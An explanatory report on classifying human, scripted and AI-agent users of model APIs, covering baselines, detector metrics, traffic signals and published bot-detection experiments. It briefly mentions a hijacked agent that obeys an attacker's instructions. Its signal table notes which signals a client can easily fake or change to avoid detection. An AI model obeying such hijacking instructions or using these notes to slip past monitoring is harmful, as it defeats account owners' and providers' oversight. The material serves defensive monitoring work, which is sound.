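# Telling human, scripted and AI agent users of model APIs apart by their behaviour

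## What a model API can see of its users, and the two questions a detector must answer

A model API lets programs send requests to an AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers sell access to businesses, which build the models into their products and internal tools. Both the providers and these businesses watch how each account behaves, because thieves steal access and some customers automate things that the provider's terms forbid. Heavy, fast, round-the-clock traffic used to be a reasonable sign of such theft or misuse, but much of it now comes from AI agents doing work that somebody has requested and paid for.

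Suppose a small software company has one API key, a secret string that gives anyone who has it access to the company's account, and staff have copied it into three places. At two in the morning, a script sends the model 4,000 customer reviews one after another, each with the same instruction to summarise. At ten, a developer asks a dozen questions over an hour in a chat window that a colleague built on the API, with long gaps for reading. After lunch, the same developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent sends 150 requests in forty minutes as it reads files, runs tests and edits code. The provider's usage records list all these requests under the same key.

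A client is whatever sends the requests. The clients here are a person using an application, a script and an agent. A script is a program that follows fixed rules. This one sends text to a model all night, but no model decides what it does next. In an AI agent, a language model chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. The model cannot open a file by itself, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and keeps its context (the record of the work so far, which the harness sends back to the model with each request). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a harness, and it can start subagents to do parts of a job.

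An account is the unit that the provider bills, and it may hold many keys. A session is a run of related requests from one account that a detector scores together. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study of how to watch the users of large shared computers, chose the session as the natural unit because it had a clear beginning and end. A model API has no log-off, so someone has to decide where one session stops and the next starts. If a developer and an agent share a key, a detector can easily score the developer's chat and the agent's run as one strange session.

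### The provider's view and the customer's view

A provider can see the activity of all its accounts, each in some detail. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, through which customers fetch their own records, breaks usage down by key, model, workspace (a subdivision of the account) and minute. It reports usage in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, with separate counts for fresh input, cached input and output. The figures usually appear within five minutes of a request.

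The provider also receives the requests themselves, which can identify the software that sent them. Claude Code, for example, begins its instructions to the model with a short block containing the client's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. It also adds headers that identify the agent sending the request. A provider can therefore often tell that a request came from a coding agent, and which subagent sent it. Anthropic warns companies that handle this traffic that the agent identifier does not identify a person or a device, and Claude Code generates a new one each time it starts a subagent.

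The provider does not know what happens inside the customer's organisation. The traffic does not show whether the person behind a key has left the company, or whether a manager approved the nightly job. The provider sees even less when the customer runs a gateway, which is a proxy between its developers and the provider. In Anthropic's description, each developer signs in to the gateway with a personal credential, and the gateway forwards everyone's requests under a single provider credential, so thirty developers appear to the provider as one key.

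Whoever runs the gateway can attribute usage to a developer or team and log every request, as Anthropic sets out, and can ask the people involved if something looks odd. But they see only one company's traffic, so only the provider can see a pattern spread over forty unrelated accounts. If someone steals the provider credential and calls the provider directly, those requests bypass the gateway, so the bill grows while the gateway's log looks normal.

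The customer also has to set up its better view deliberately. Anthropic advises one key per developer, since a shared key hides who made each request and can't be revoked for one person who leaves without cutting off everyone else. The company that uses the same key in three places has lost this view. Separate keys for the script, the chat window and the agent would have taken almost no effort to set up, and would have sorted most of the day's traffic before any statistical analysis.

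When a customer sells its own application, the provider has no direct dealings with the people who use it. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such customers send a safety identifier with each request. This is a stable label for the end user, made by hashing an email address or internal ID (turning it into a code that hides the original). OpenAI can use the label to block one abusive user, but if it is missing, OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity activity on its cyber models by suspending the whole organisation's access to them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with a session ID used for visitors who have not signed in.

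These labels are useful but limited. The customer's own software fills them in, so the provider has to trust them. At OpenAI, they do not carry over between APIs, and a blocked user can get a new label by opening a second account with the customer, unless the customer prevents it.

### Client type and authorisation

A detector on a model API must answer two questions about a session. The first is whether a human, a script or an agent sent it, and the second is whether the use was authorised. Use is authorised only if both the account's owner and the provider's terms allow it. Examples are easy to find for every combination of client type and authorisation.

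| Client | Authorised use | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A developer asks questions in the company's chat window | A former employee goes on chatting with a key that nobody revoked |
| Script | A nightly job summarises customer reviews | A customer's program covertly collects answers in bulk to train a rival model, against the provider's terms |
| Agent | A coding agent fixes a bug that a developer gave it | A thief runs a coding agent on a stolen key |

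The thief may use the same coding agent as the developer, in which case both sessions send the same headers and make tool calls in the same bursts. A classifier that labels both sessions "agent" is correct, but the label doesn't help the key's owner detect the theft. Similarly, a detector that trusts human typing rhythms would miss the former employee. The program that harvests answers for a rival model (distillation) runs on a paid account with its own valid key, and superficially it looks much like the review job. A hijacked agent is even harder to detect. It is a legitimate agent that follows an attacker's instructions while using its own valid key, so both the client and the key are what the owner expects.

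Authorisation depends on who gave permission for what, as set out in the customer's records and the provider's terms. Traffic can only supply evidence about it. Client type does leave direct traces in the traffic, but its categories are less distinct than the grid suggests. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report from the network company Cloudflare that behaviour on websites often shifts from human to agent and back within one session, as when a shopper browses in person and leaves the checkout to an assistant. A session on a model API similarly shifts from agent to human when a developer interrupts a coding agent to type a correction.

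Lee and Elmore also recall the old rule of thumb in web security that bots are bad and humans are good. The rule uses client type as a substitute for authorisation, and on websites it had some merit. Thales (2026), a French technology group that sells bot protection, put bots at just over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) put bad bots at 40% of all internet traffic, and Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* gives the remaining 13% as benign automation. On those figures, a guess that any given piece of automated traffic was bad would have been right about three times in four, which is much better than chance but a poor standard for blocking people's business.

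Other counts of web traffic differ. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had bots at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. It also quotes an analyst who says the counts vary because no company sees the whole web and there is no standard way to measure. Most of the bots in these figures are not agents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) cites the security firm HUMAN, which found that agents carrying out tasks in a browser produced only about 1.7% of AI-driven web traffic in 2025, while crawlers gathering training data produced 68%. Still, HUMAN found that traffic from such agents grew by 7,851% in a year. Thales could count only the AI clients that it detected or that declared themselves, so AI's true share of web traffic may be higher.

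These figures all come from websites and the applications behind them, where visitors were once normally humans with browsers. They do not give the share of agents on a model API, and the three-in-four guess does not apply there either. Software sends every request to a model API, including the developer's chat messages, and most customers are there to buy automation. The nearest figure in this group comes from the payments company Stripe, which reported that agents issued 70% of the commands used to fetch data through its API. Stripe's API is of a different kind, but the figure shows how common non-human clients have become where programs are the intended users.

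### What a baseline measures

Detectors usually spot misuse of an account by comparing new activity with a behavioural baseline, a statistical description of the account's usual activity. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is security software that keeps baselines for people, machines and accounts, and scores departures from them. Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* describes how such a system builds a profile of each user and entity from sign-ins, locations, data access patterns, and server and network device logs. It then raises an alert when, for example, a user starts an abnormally large data transfer.

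The method began as a way to watch an organisation's own staff. In 1980, James P. Anderson Co. proposed learning a "normal" range for each user from logs that the computer centre kept for accounting, much as model providers start from token counts that they need for billing. One worked example compared five users' hourly logons on two days about three weeks apart, and added up the squared differences for each user. Three users scored 0, 8 and 11. The other two scored 41 and 107, so a sensible cutoff would have flagged them for a closer look. The commercial label "user behaviour analytics" came much later. *Protection d'un système d'information par une intelligence artificielle* (Fauvelle, Dey and Navers, 2018) dates the field's prominence in security from a 2014 guide to the subject by the research firm Gartner, and names data leaks and insider threats (attacks from within an organisation's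 own systems) as its best-known targets. In 2015 Gartner coined the longer name "user and entity behaviour analytics" (UEBA) to include servers, routers and connected devices, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*. The latest addition is AI agents, for which the UEBA vendor Exabeam introduced a product in September 2025, according to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), so far only a draft, proposes a common format for recording what agents do.

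A baseline directly shows whether an account's behaviour has changed, which is neither of the questions in the grid. Fauvelle and colleagues, who built such a system at Airbus, write that the learning does not distinguish good from evil and only detects changes in behaviour, so a hostile pattern that lasts long enough gradually becomes the norm. They call this an intrinsic defect of UEBA. Microsoft, which sells UEBA software, also acknowledges that an anomaly by itself need not be malicious or even suspicious.

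An account's behaviour on a model API can easily change for harmless reasons. On the day the small software company first tries a coding agent, its traffic goes from a dozen requests an hour to 150 in forty minutes, all of them authorised. An account can also be harmful without any change in its behaviour. If somebody opened it for abuse and it has behaved the same way since its first day, a detector has no innocent past to compare it with.

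The 1980 study already covered much of this. It described an intruder with a valid name and password as "a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned". It suggested that the intruder's activity might add to the owner's and so show up as odd hours, unusual frequency or unusual volume. It offered less hope of catching authorised users who misuse their access, because their records may contain nothing abnormal. It also noted that use outside normal hours is undetectable if a user's normal hours cover the whole day. This limit matters more now because agents can keep an account active through the night.

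Inferring that an account has been stolen because its behaviour has changed therefore assumes that the owner's use is fairly steady and that the intruder's use differs from it. Both assumptions were reasonable for office staff who logged on at nine and went home at five. Agents weaken the first assumption for any account that runs them, and a thief who uses the same kind of agent as the owner weakens the second.

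### Four measures of a detector

Four numbers describe how well a detector performs, whichever question it answers. Suppose a provider scores 10,000 sessions and 100 of them are harmful (these figures are invented).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. About seven in ten alerts are therefore false, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, and that share rises as abuse gets rarer if recall and the false positive rate stay the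 same.

People also use "false positives" loosely for the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless. In this example that share is 71%, while the false positive rate is 2%, so it is worth checking which one a vendor means. Accuracy is of little help, because a detector that never flagged anything would label 99% of sessions correctly, compared with 97.8% for the detector above.

All four numbers depend on what counts as a positive case. The nightly script is a correct detection if the task is to find automation, but a false alarm if the task is to find theft. A perfect bot detector run on the small company's single key would flag the script and the coding agent but not the developer's chat. Its precision as a theft detector that day would be zero, because both flags would be false alarms.

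## Choosing which signals to record

Much of bot detection on websites depends on the browser. Code in a page can record how a visitor moves the pointer, scrolls and types, and the site can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A plain call to a model API arrives as a finished block of text, with no page in which to record these actions or show a puzzle, so the developer's question from the chat window looks much like one of the script's 4,000 reviews. The company that built the chat window could record typing there, but the provider would see the results only if the company passed them on.

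The provider still has the connection, the request and the account to go on.

### The connection

The network address shows which network a request came from. A data-centre address is suspicious on a shopping site, because shoppers don't normally connect from data centres, but it is common on a model API, because many customers run their software there. A client can also change its address easily by using a proxy or a rented server.

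A TLS fingerprint describes the client software that opens a connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and a client starts each connection by listing the TLS versions, encryption methods (ciphers) and optional features (extensions) it supports. Different libraries send different lists. JA4, one such fingerprint, condenses the list into a three-part label. The first part includes the TLS version and the numbers of ciphers and extensions, the second is a hash of the ciphers, and the third is a hash that covers the extensions. JA4 sorts the ciphers and extensions before hashing them, because some browsers shuffle their extensions and would otherwise get a new label each time. In *Bot detection through behavioural signals*, a master's thesis on web traffic, Jarad (2026) found that the cipher hash and the two counts contributed most to the classifiers, and argues that bots find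 these fingerprints harder to fake at scale.

On the web, a label based on how a client opens connections can expose a bot that claims to be Chrome but connects like a Python library. Clients of a model API have no need to pose as browsers. A script, an agent and a thief with a stolen key all produce the same label if they use the same Python library. The label is more useful for detecting change, since a new label on an old key means that the owner has changed software or that somebody else may have the key.

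Headers are text fields that the client's software attaches to a request, usually including the library's name and version. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from Exabeam, a vendor of user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), lists this information among the gateway records that defenders can use to infer agent activity. Headers are very easy to record, and honest users rarely change them. But anyone can write anything in a header, so a familiar one is very weak evidence of what sent the request.

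### Timing and volume

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) from 43 developers. The developers took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and one in ten of these pauses lasted more than 20 minutes. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds. If a request follows the previous answer within a second, it's very unlikely that a person read that answer first, though the sender could be a script as easily as an agent.

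A long pause is much weaker evidence that the user is a person. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 35,037 sessions of a coding agent from one day of production traffic in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. The median session was executing for 20% of its lifetime. Most idle stretches lasted between one and ten minutes, while the agent waited for approval, a subagent or a new instruction. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports similar median gaps between calls for a chat application and three agentic ones. The chat application made most of its calls without a new message from the user, so one question typed into a chat window may produce several requests.

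Concurrency, the number of requests under way at once, helps a little. A person using one window seldom has several requests under way, while a script with several workers or an agent with subagents often does.

Researchers measure burstiness with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. Requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate give a CV of 1, and a higher value means they come in clumps. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba Cloud's model service. Traffic to the general-purpose models was often bursty, probably because programs submitted requests in batches, while traffic to a role-playing model, where people chat, was not. But burstiness doesn't reliably indicate automation. Requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 weren't bursty either, and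 traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but calm by Thursday.

In the same study, a few clients (there, end users or applications) sent most of the traffic. For one model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and for R1, ten of 25,913 sent half. An average over all requests therefore mostly reflects a few large clients. When Xiang and colleagues followed the largest clients of the first model for two days, burstiness and request lengths stayed fairly steady while request rates varied widely. This suggests that request rate, though the obvious signal to set an alarm on, is the least steady of the three for legitimate heavy users.

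### Context, caching and tool calls

An agent's requests are distinctive because most of their input repeats earlier requests. The harness resends a growing context at every step, and the provider can read the repeated part from a cache at a lower price. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the median step had about 119,000 cached input tokens, 875 new ones and 214 output tokens. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a cache could supply over 80% of the input in two traces from a commercial coding-agent service, compared with 54–62% in earlier chat traffic.

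OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, labels each API key every month as agentic, human or mixed. Its *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that cached input made up just under 90% of the tokens on agentic keys in September 2026. Output made up about 1% of tokens on agentic keys and 12% on human keys. The cached share on agentic keys was closer to 60% in January, so a cut-off chosen then would have been out of date within months.

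OpenRouter infers these labels from behaviour. It weighs seven signals, including tool-call frequency, the seconds between responses and the number of turns, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Because tool-call frequency helps determine the label, "agentic" keys will naturally call tools often, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how many agents the labels miss. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) compares that 76% share with 8% a year earlier. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses a simpler test on the same platform, counting tokens in responses that end with a tool call. These also made up most tokens by the summer of 2026. Both measures count tokens, which makes agents look more numerous than a count of users would.

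The tool call is probably the best single sign of an agent. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, points out that a request can offer tools the model never uses, so it makes sense to record both the offer and the call. Some harnesses describe their tools in ordinary text and pick the commands out of the model's reply. The provider's log then contains no tool calls, and an agent's requests can look like a chat.

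The length of the loop varies widely. In Zhu and colleagues' data, each developer instruction led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median session had 25 tool calls and cost $0.61 at list prices. One in a hundred sessions had more than 1,400 tool calls, and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, so a legitimate session can cost nearly 300 times the median. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar spread in how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

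The order of tool calls is also a useful signal. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran agents on five benchmarks and found that they mostly read and explored early on, then shifted to executing and writing. Some requests don't fit this pattern because the harness generates them for its own operation. For example, when a context grows too long, the harness has the model summarise it. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 of these summarisation events, with an average input of 176,000 tokens and an output of 5,000. The usual output is a couple of hundred tokens, so these events could easily be mistaken for data extraction.

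Most of these measurements come from coding. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. An agent that handles insurance claims may behave quite differently.

### Prompts and account records

The structure of a prompt can identify the harness. Wang and colleagues note that all sessions from one harness open with the same template. Chang and colleagues examined a session in which fixed material, such as tool descriptions, made up 99.7% of the first input. A provider can therefore recognise the harness by hashing the opening of a prompt, without storing the user's words, but it has to process those words to learn the topic.

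Account records include the account's age, payment method and billing country. Aubakirova and colleagues preferred billing country to network address for estimating location, though they warn that a company may bill several regions through one account. Account records help most against accounts opened for abuse. They help less against stolen keys, because the thief's requests appear under the owner's established account.

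The ratings in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Signal | What it reveals | How easily a client can change it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The network of the client, or of its gateway | Easily | Moderate: rough location, sometimes the employer |
| TLS fingerprint | The library that opened the connection | With some effort, by changing or imitating a library | Low: many users share one label |
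| Headers | The software and version that the client declares | Trivially | Low, unless they carry user labels |
| Timing and concurrency | Whether anyone could have read the last answer; parallel work | Slowing down is easy but costs time | Moderate: working hours and habits |
| Tokens, model and cache use | Whether requests build on a growing context | Possible, but extra tokens cost money | Low to moderate |
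| Tool definitions, calls and loop length | Whether a model is choosing actions, and of what kind | Moderately; a harness can put tools in plain text | Moderate: tool names can expose internal systems |
| Prompt structure | The harness or template | Easily, by rewording | Moderate, or lower with hashes |
| Prompt topic | The purpose of the work | Hard to change without changing the work | High |
| Account age and payment | Who is responsible, and for how long | Age takes time; a thief inherits both | High: these identify a person or company |

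### Three log extracts

These invented extracts show five consecutive requests from each of the small software company's clients. The pause is the time between the end of the previous answer and the next request, and the other figures are token counts.

| Client | Pause (seconds) | New input | Cached input | Output | Ended in a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 420 | 0 | 310 | No |
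| Person | 95 | 780 | 0 | 420 | No |
| Person | 48 | 1,240 | 0 | 280 | No |
| Person | 410 | 1,580 | 0 | 390 | No |
| Person | 74 | 484 | 1,536 | 350 | No |
| Script | – | 640 | 0 | 75 | No |
| Script | 0.2 | 590 | 0 | 70 | No |
| Script | 0.2 | 710 | 0 | 82 | No |
| Script | 0.3 | 655 | 0 | 78 | No |
| Script | 0.2 | 620 | 0 | 74 | No |
| Agent | – | 600 | 16,000 | 120 | Yes |
| Agent | 0.3 | 2,020 | 16,600 | 90 | Yes |
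| Agent | 0.2 | 940 | 18,620 | 210 | Yes |
| Agent | 38 | 1,610 | 19,560 | 260 | Yes |
| Agent | 0.4 | 660 | 21,170 | 180 | No |

A detector would reduce each extract to a few features:

| Feature | Person | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pause | 84.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| CV of the pauses | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Cached input as a share of all tokens | 20% | 0% | 93% |
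| Output as a share of all tokens | 22% | 11% | 1% |
| Responses ending in a tool call | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total input, first request to last | 420 to 2,020 | 640 to 620 | 16,600 to 21,830 |

The median pause separates the person from the two programs but hardly separates the script from the agent. The tool calls and growing context separate those two. The agent's CV is high because one test run took 38 seconds while everything else took a fraction of a second. Output share is a poor way to identify the script, because its 11% is close to the 12% that OpenRouter reports for human keys. These extracts are tidier than real logs. A script that sends a long shared manual with every review would have a high cached share, and a busier chat application would make calls of its own between the person's questions.

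### Shared keys and gateways

Now suppose the three clients share a key and run at the same time. The pooled log has a cached share of 85% and an output share of 3%, which looks like an agent, although ten of the fifteen requests came from the person and the script. The agent's requests are so large that they largely determine both shares. Tool calls end 27% of the responses, which matches none of the three clients. A change in the person's behaviour would barely affect any of these numbers.

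A gateway adds to the problem by replacing its users' network addresses and TLS fingerprints with its own, though the company still knows who signed in. For example, *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* (Lu, Johnson and Kumar) describes a Cloudflare gateway that adds a verified user ID to the record of each request. But Exabeam points out that agents often run on a person's credentials or a service account, so the log shows a familiar name and doesn't reveal that an agent made the request.

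Even when an API key has only one user, its requests need to be divided into sessions. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to link separate requests to its public API into sessions of agent activity. Wang and colleagues reconstructed sessions by splitting each prompt into 512-token blocks and hashing them. They linked two requests from the same user if the second came one turn after the first and began with all of the first one's blocks. This method doesn't need the text, but it assumes that contexts only grow. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Codex sent a shorter context than before on 31% of user-initiated steps. If the shorter context has fewer blocks, the method can't link it to the previous request.

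Perhaps partly for this reason, the two studies report very different session lengths. Wang and colleagues found an average of 2.3 turns per session, while Zhu and colleagues, who had the harness's own logs, found an average of about 82 model calls. The users also differed, and Wang and colleagues' traces covered only two hours, which cut long sessions short. Still, a defender shouldn't take a normal session length from a study that defined sessions differently.

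### What privacy and retention rules remove

Some customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers. The provider may still be able to keep token counts, timings and tool-call flags, which are enough for a good deal of analysis. Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic without seeing any text. But an investigator who gets an alert a week later can't go back and read what the client asked for. If the provider wants to record the topic or the template, it has to extract them as the request passes through, and the agreement has to allow that.

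OpenRouter's arrangement for that study is one example of such extraction. Customers who opted in got a discount, and a classifier processed up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts in memory, keeping only category counts. By design, nobody could trace a category back to a user, which protects privacy but makes the data useless for monitoring an account. Even with traceable labels, sampling one request in 400 would miss every request in a 150-request agent run about two times in three.

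Hashes are a compromise, but they aren't anonymous. Anyone who can guess a prompt can hash the guess and look for a match, so the provider should mix a secret key into the hash. It can also use pseudonyms for users and projects, and character counts in place of the text, as Zhu and colleagues did in the sessions they released.

Metadata is itself sensitive. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the size and timing of encrypted packets, which an eavesdropper can observe, to identify which of 50 agents a person was using. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They then guessed the occupations of 49 volunteers from the mix of agents each one preferred. The correct occupation, out of 12 broad groups, was among their top three guesses 69% of the time. A provider has much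 richer records than an eavesdropper, so it needs limits on how long it keeps timings and tool names, and on who can look at them, even if it never stores a prompt.

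## Classifying the client: what bot-detection experiments show

Researchers have mostly tested client classifiers on websites, where the server can observe activity in the visitor's browser as well as incoming requests. The best classifiers make almost no mistakes, but much of their evidence comes from mouse movements, typing and scrolling. A model API never receives this data, so a provider can't simply adopt the results.

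### Humans, bots and agents on one shopping site

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) gave all three types of client the same three tasks on a test shopping site. The tasks were to put two specified Wi-Fi adapters in the cart, choose a USB drive for at most $22, and choose two wireless mice within a budget. Twelve people did each task twice on their own devices. Three agents used a language model to choose their actions, while six bots followed fixed rules, so "bot" here means much the same as "script". Three of the bots were impostors, one of which generated mouse and keyboard input to pass as a person, while the other two worked through tools made for agents. Of the 720 visits, 72 were by people, 432 by bots and 216 by agents.

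| Median per visit | Human | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 14 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Time from first request to last | 39.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 43.6 seconds |
| Gap between requests | 0.59 seconds | 0.40 seconds | 3.22 seconds |

The agents' visits lasted about as long as the people's, but the agents left much longer gaps between requests, presumably while the model chose its next action. The people's gaps were probably short because a browser often sends several requests after one click. Xu and Li consider these timings unreliable evidence because a client can easily change them.

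TLS fingerprints did no better, because bots and agents that used the same tool had identical fingerprints, and the fingerprint of an ordinary Chrome browser matched several of theirs. The human fingerprints came from separate checks of Chrome and Safari, not from the participants' own devices.

The classifiers therefore used 40 other features, in five groups. Browser features described the window, screen and device. Activity features counted requests, clicks, text inputs and scrolls. The other groups covered input (such as pointer movements and keystrokes), the sequence of actions, and timing. Each classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, and the four people in the test set did not appear in the training data. The simplest bot, which sends web requests without a browser, most resembles a client of a model API, but Xu and Li left it out because it produces no page events.

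| Classifier | Humans correct (of 24) | Bots correct (of 360) | Bots labelled as agents | Agents correct (of 216) | Agents labelled as bots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24 | 313 | 47 | 216 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Support vector machine | 24 | 314 | 46 | 216 | 0 | 92.3% |
| Random forest | 24 | 360 | 0 | 216 | 0 | 100% |
| XGBoost | 24 | 360 | 0 | 209 | 7 | 98.8% |

Average accuracy was 95.8%, and every error confused a bot with an agent. Logistic regression identified every agent, but it mislabelled 39% of the bot visits on the wireless-mouse task, where it made all 47 of its errors. Over all three tasks, its false positive rate for the label "agent" was 13%. At that rate, more than half of its "agent" labels would be wrong on a service where scripts outnumber agents ten to one.

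The perfect score on humans rests on only 24 visits. If the visits were independent, a classifier that mislabels 12% of human visits would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty. They weren't independent, because the same four people made all of them.

To see which features mattered, Xu and Li started with the browser group and added the others one at a time, measuring macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes). Activity raised it by 15.7 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the classifier, and timing, added last, raised it by another 6.2 to 8.1. Sequence helped a little, and input features had mixed effects. These gains depend on the order, because a group added early is credited with any information it shares with later groups. The bigger problem for a model API is that the activity and timing groups mix requests with clicks and scrolls, which a server doesn't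 receive, and the experiment gives no score for requests alone.

### Why browser fingerprints look weak in one experiment and strong in another

Three other experiments compared agents with people but recorded different data. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven browsing agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did every task three times on their own computers. One classifier used 418 browser features, such as screen size and installed fonts, and another used 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The behavioural classifier was almost perfect, partly because the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target while the students' moved continuously across the page. The agents also typed implausibly fast, with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys, or put the text into the field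 without typing.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) collected network addresses, TLS fingerprints, HTTP headers and browser attributes from six agents and several older automation tools, but they did not record behaviour. Their classifier used 1,370 visits. The researchers made the human visits themselves, from two Linux machines.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of evidence and scored them separately. They ran six agents and three conventional web crawlers 30 times each, and recruited 30 people. The test site had small puzzles, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel.

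| Evidence | Wang and colleagues (F1) | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | 0.60 | – |
| TLS fingerprint | – | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| HTTP headers | – | Included in browser attributes | 0.82 |
| Browser attributes | 0.82 | 0.93 | – |
| Request timing | – | – | 0.86 |
| Mouse, typing and scrolling | 0.999 | – | 1.00 |
| Everything recorded | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

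These scores measure how well a classifier identified each particular agent or tool, which is harder than sorting visitors into humans, scripts and agents. They are not strictly comparable, because each experiment used its own list of classes. For instance, Kang and colleagues' behavioural classifier had an easier task than their other classifiers, because the crawlers produced no page events and were left out of its classes.

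Browser fingerprints look weak in *FP-Agent*, but Fayolle and colleagues could separate every agent without behavioural data. The experiments' designs explain most of the difference. Three of the agents in *FP-Agent* (OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use) ran in similar browsers on the same test computers, so they often had identical fingerprints. A classifier can only assign a shared fingerprint to the agent that had it most often in training. The students' fingerprints didn't match any agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn that this is partly because the students brought their own computers, and that overlaps may well occur in practice.

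Several of the agents Fayolle and colleagues tested ran on cloud machines with unusual features. ChatGPT Agent always reported the same screen size and 13 processor cores, and Skyvern reported 32 cores. The fingerprints in this study also included HTTP headers, which *FP-Agent* didn't use. Agents that ran on a local machine were much harder to identify by address or TLS, since they shared both with the human visitors' browsers. The two experiments are compatible because a fingerprint identifies the environment an agent runs in, and this identifies the agent only if it has an environment of its own.

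Kang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical network fingerprints, and the F1 score for recognising Gemini from TLS or headers was zero. The score for recognising humans from TLS was 0.97, but all 30 participants used the same laptop, to keep their own network addresses out of the logs, so the classifier may largely have learned to recognise that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal the source, the human score fell to 0.84.

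Behaviour depends less on the machine but more on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features kept the score above 0.93. Xu and Li's random forest made no errors on unfamiliar tasks, but all three of their tasks involved shopping on the same site. Booking a flight and writing a forum post require more varied actions, and what a model API's customers do varies far more still.

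### Recognising the model or application behind an agent

Behaviour can also reveal which model controls an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same harness on Wikipedia and Amazon. They included no human visitors because they assumed the website had already recognised the visitor as an agent. A classifier identified the model from clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and their timing, with an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. A random guess among 14 models would be right about 7% of the time. The most informative features were the pauses between actions and how much those pauses varied.

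A model provider doesn't need this, because it knows which of its models a client is calling. Another result from Lugoloobi and colleagues matters more to a provider. They trained classifiers for six models in one harness and tested them in another, and F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve. Training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The same model can therefore behave very differently in different harnesses. A provider that trains a classifier on agents from one popular coding tool shouldn't expect it to work on agents in other tools.

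Classifiers also did poorly on a website they weren't trained on, scoring only 0.26 to 0.30 when trained on Wikipedia visits and tested on Amazon, or the reverse. Identification took many events, with average F1 rising from 0.27 after ten events to 0.72 after 100. An agent that makes only a few requests might finish before such a classifier became useful.

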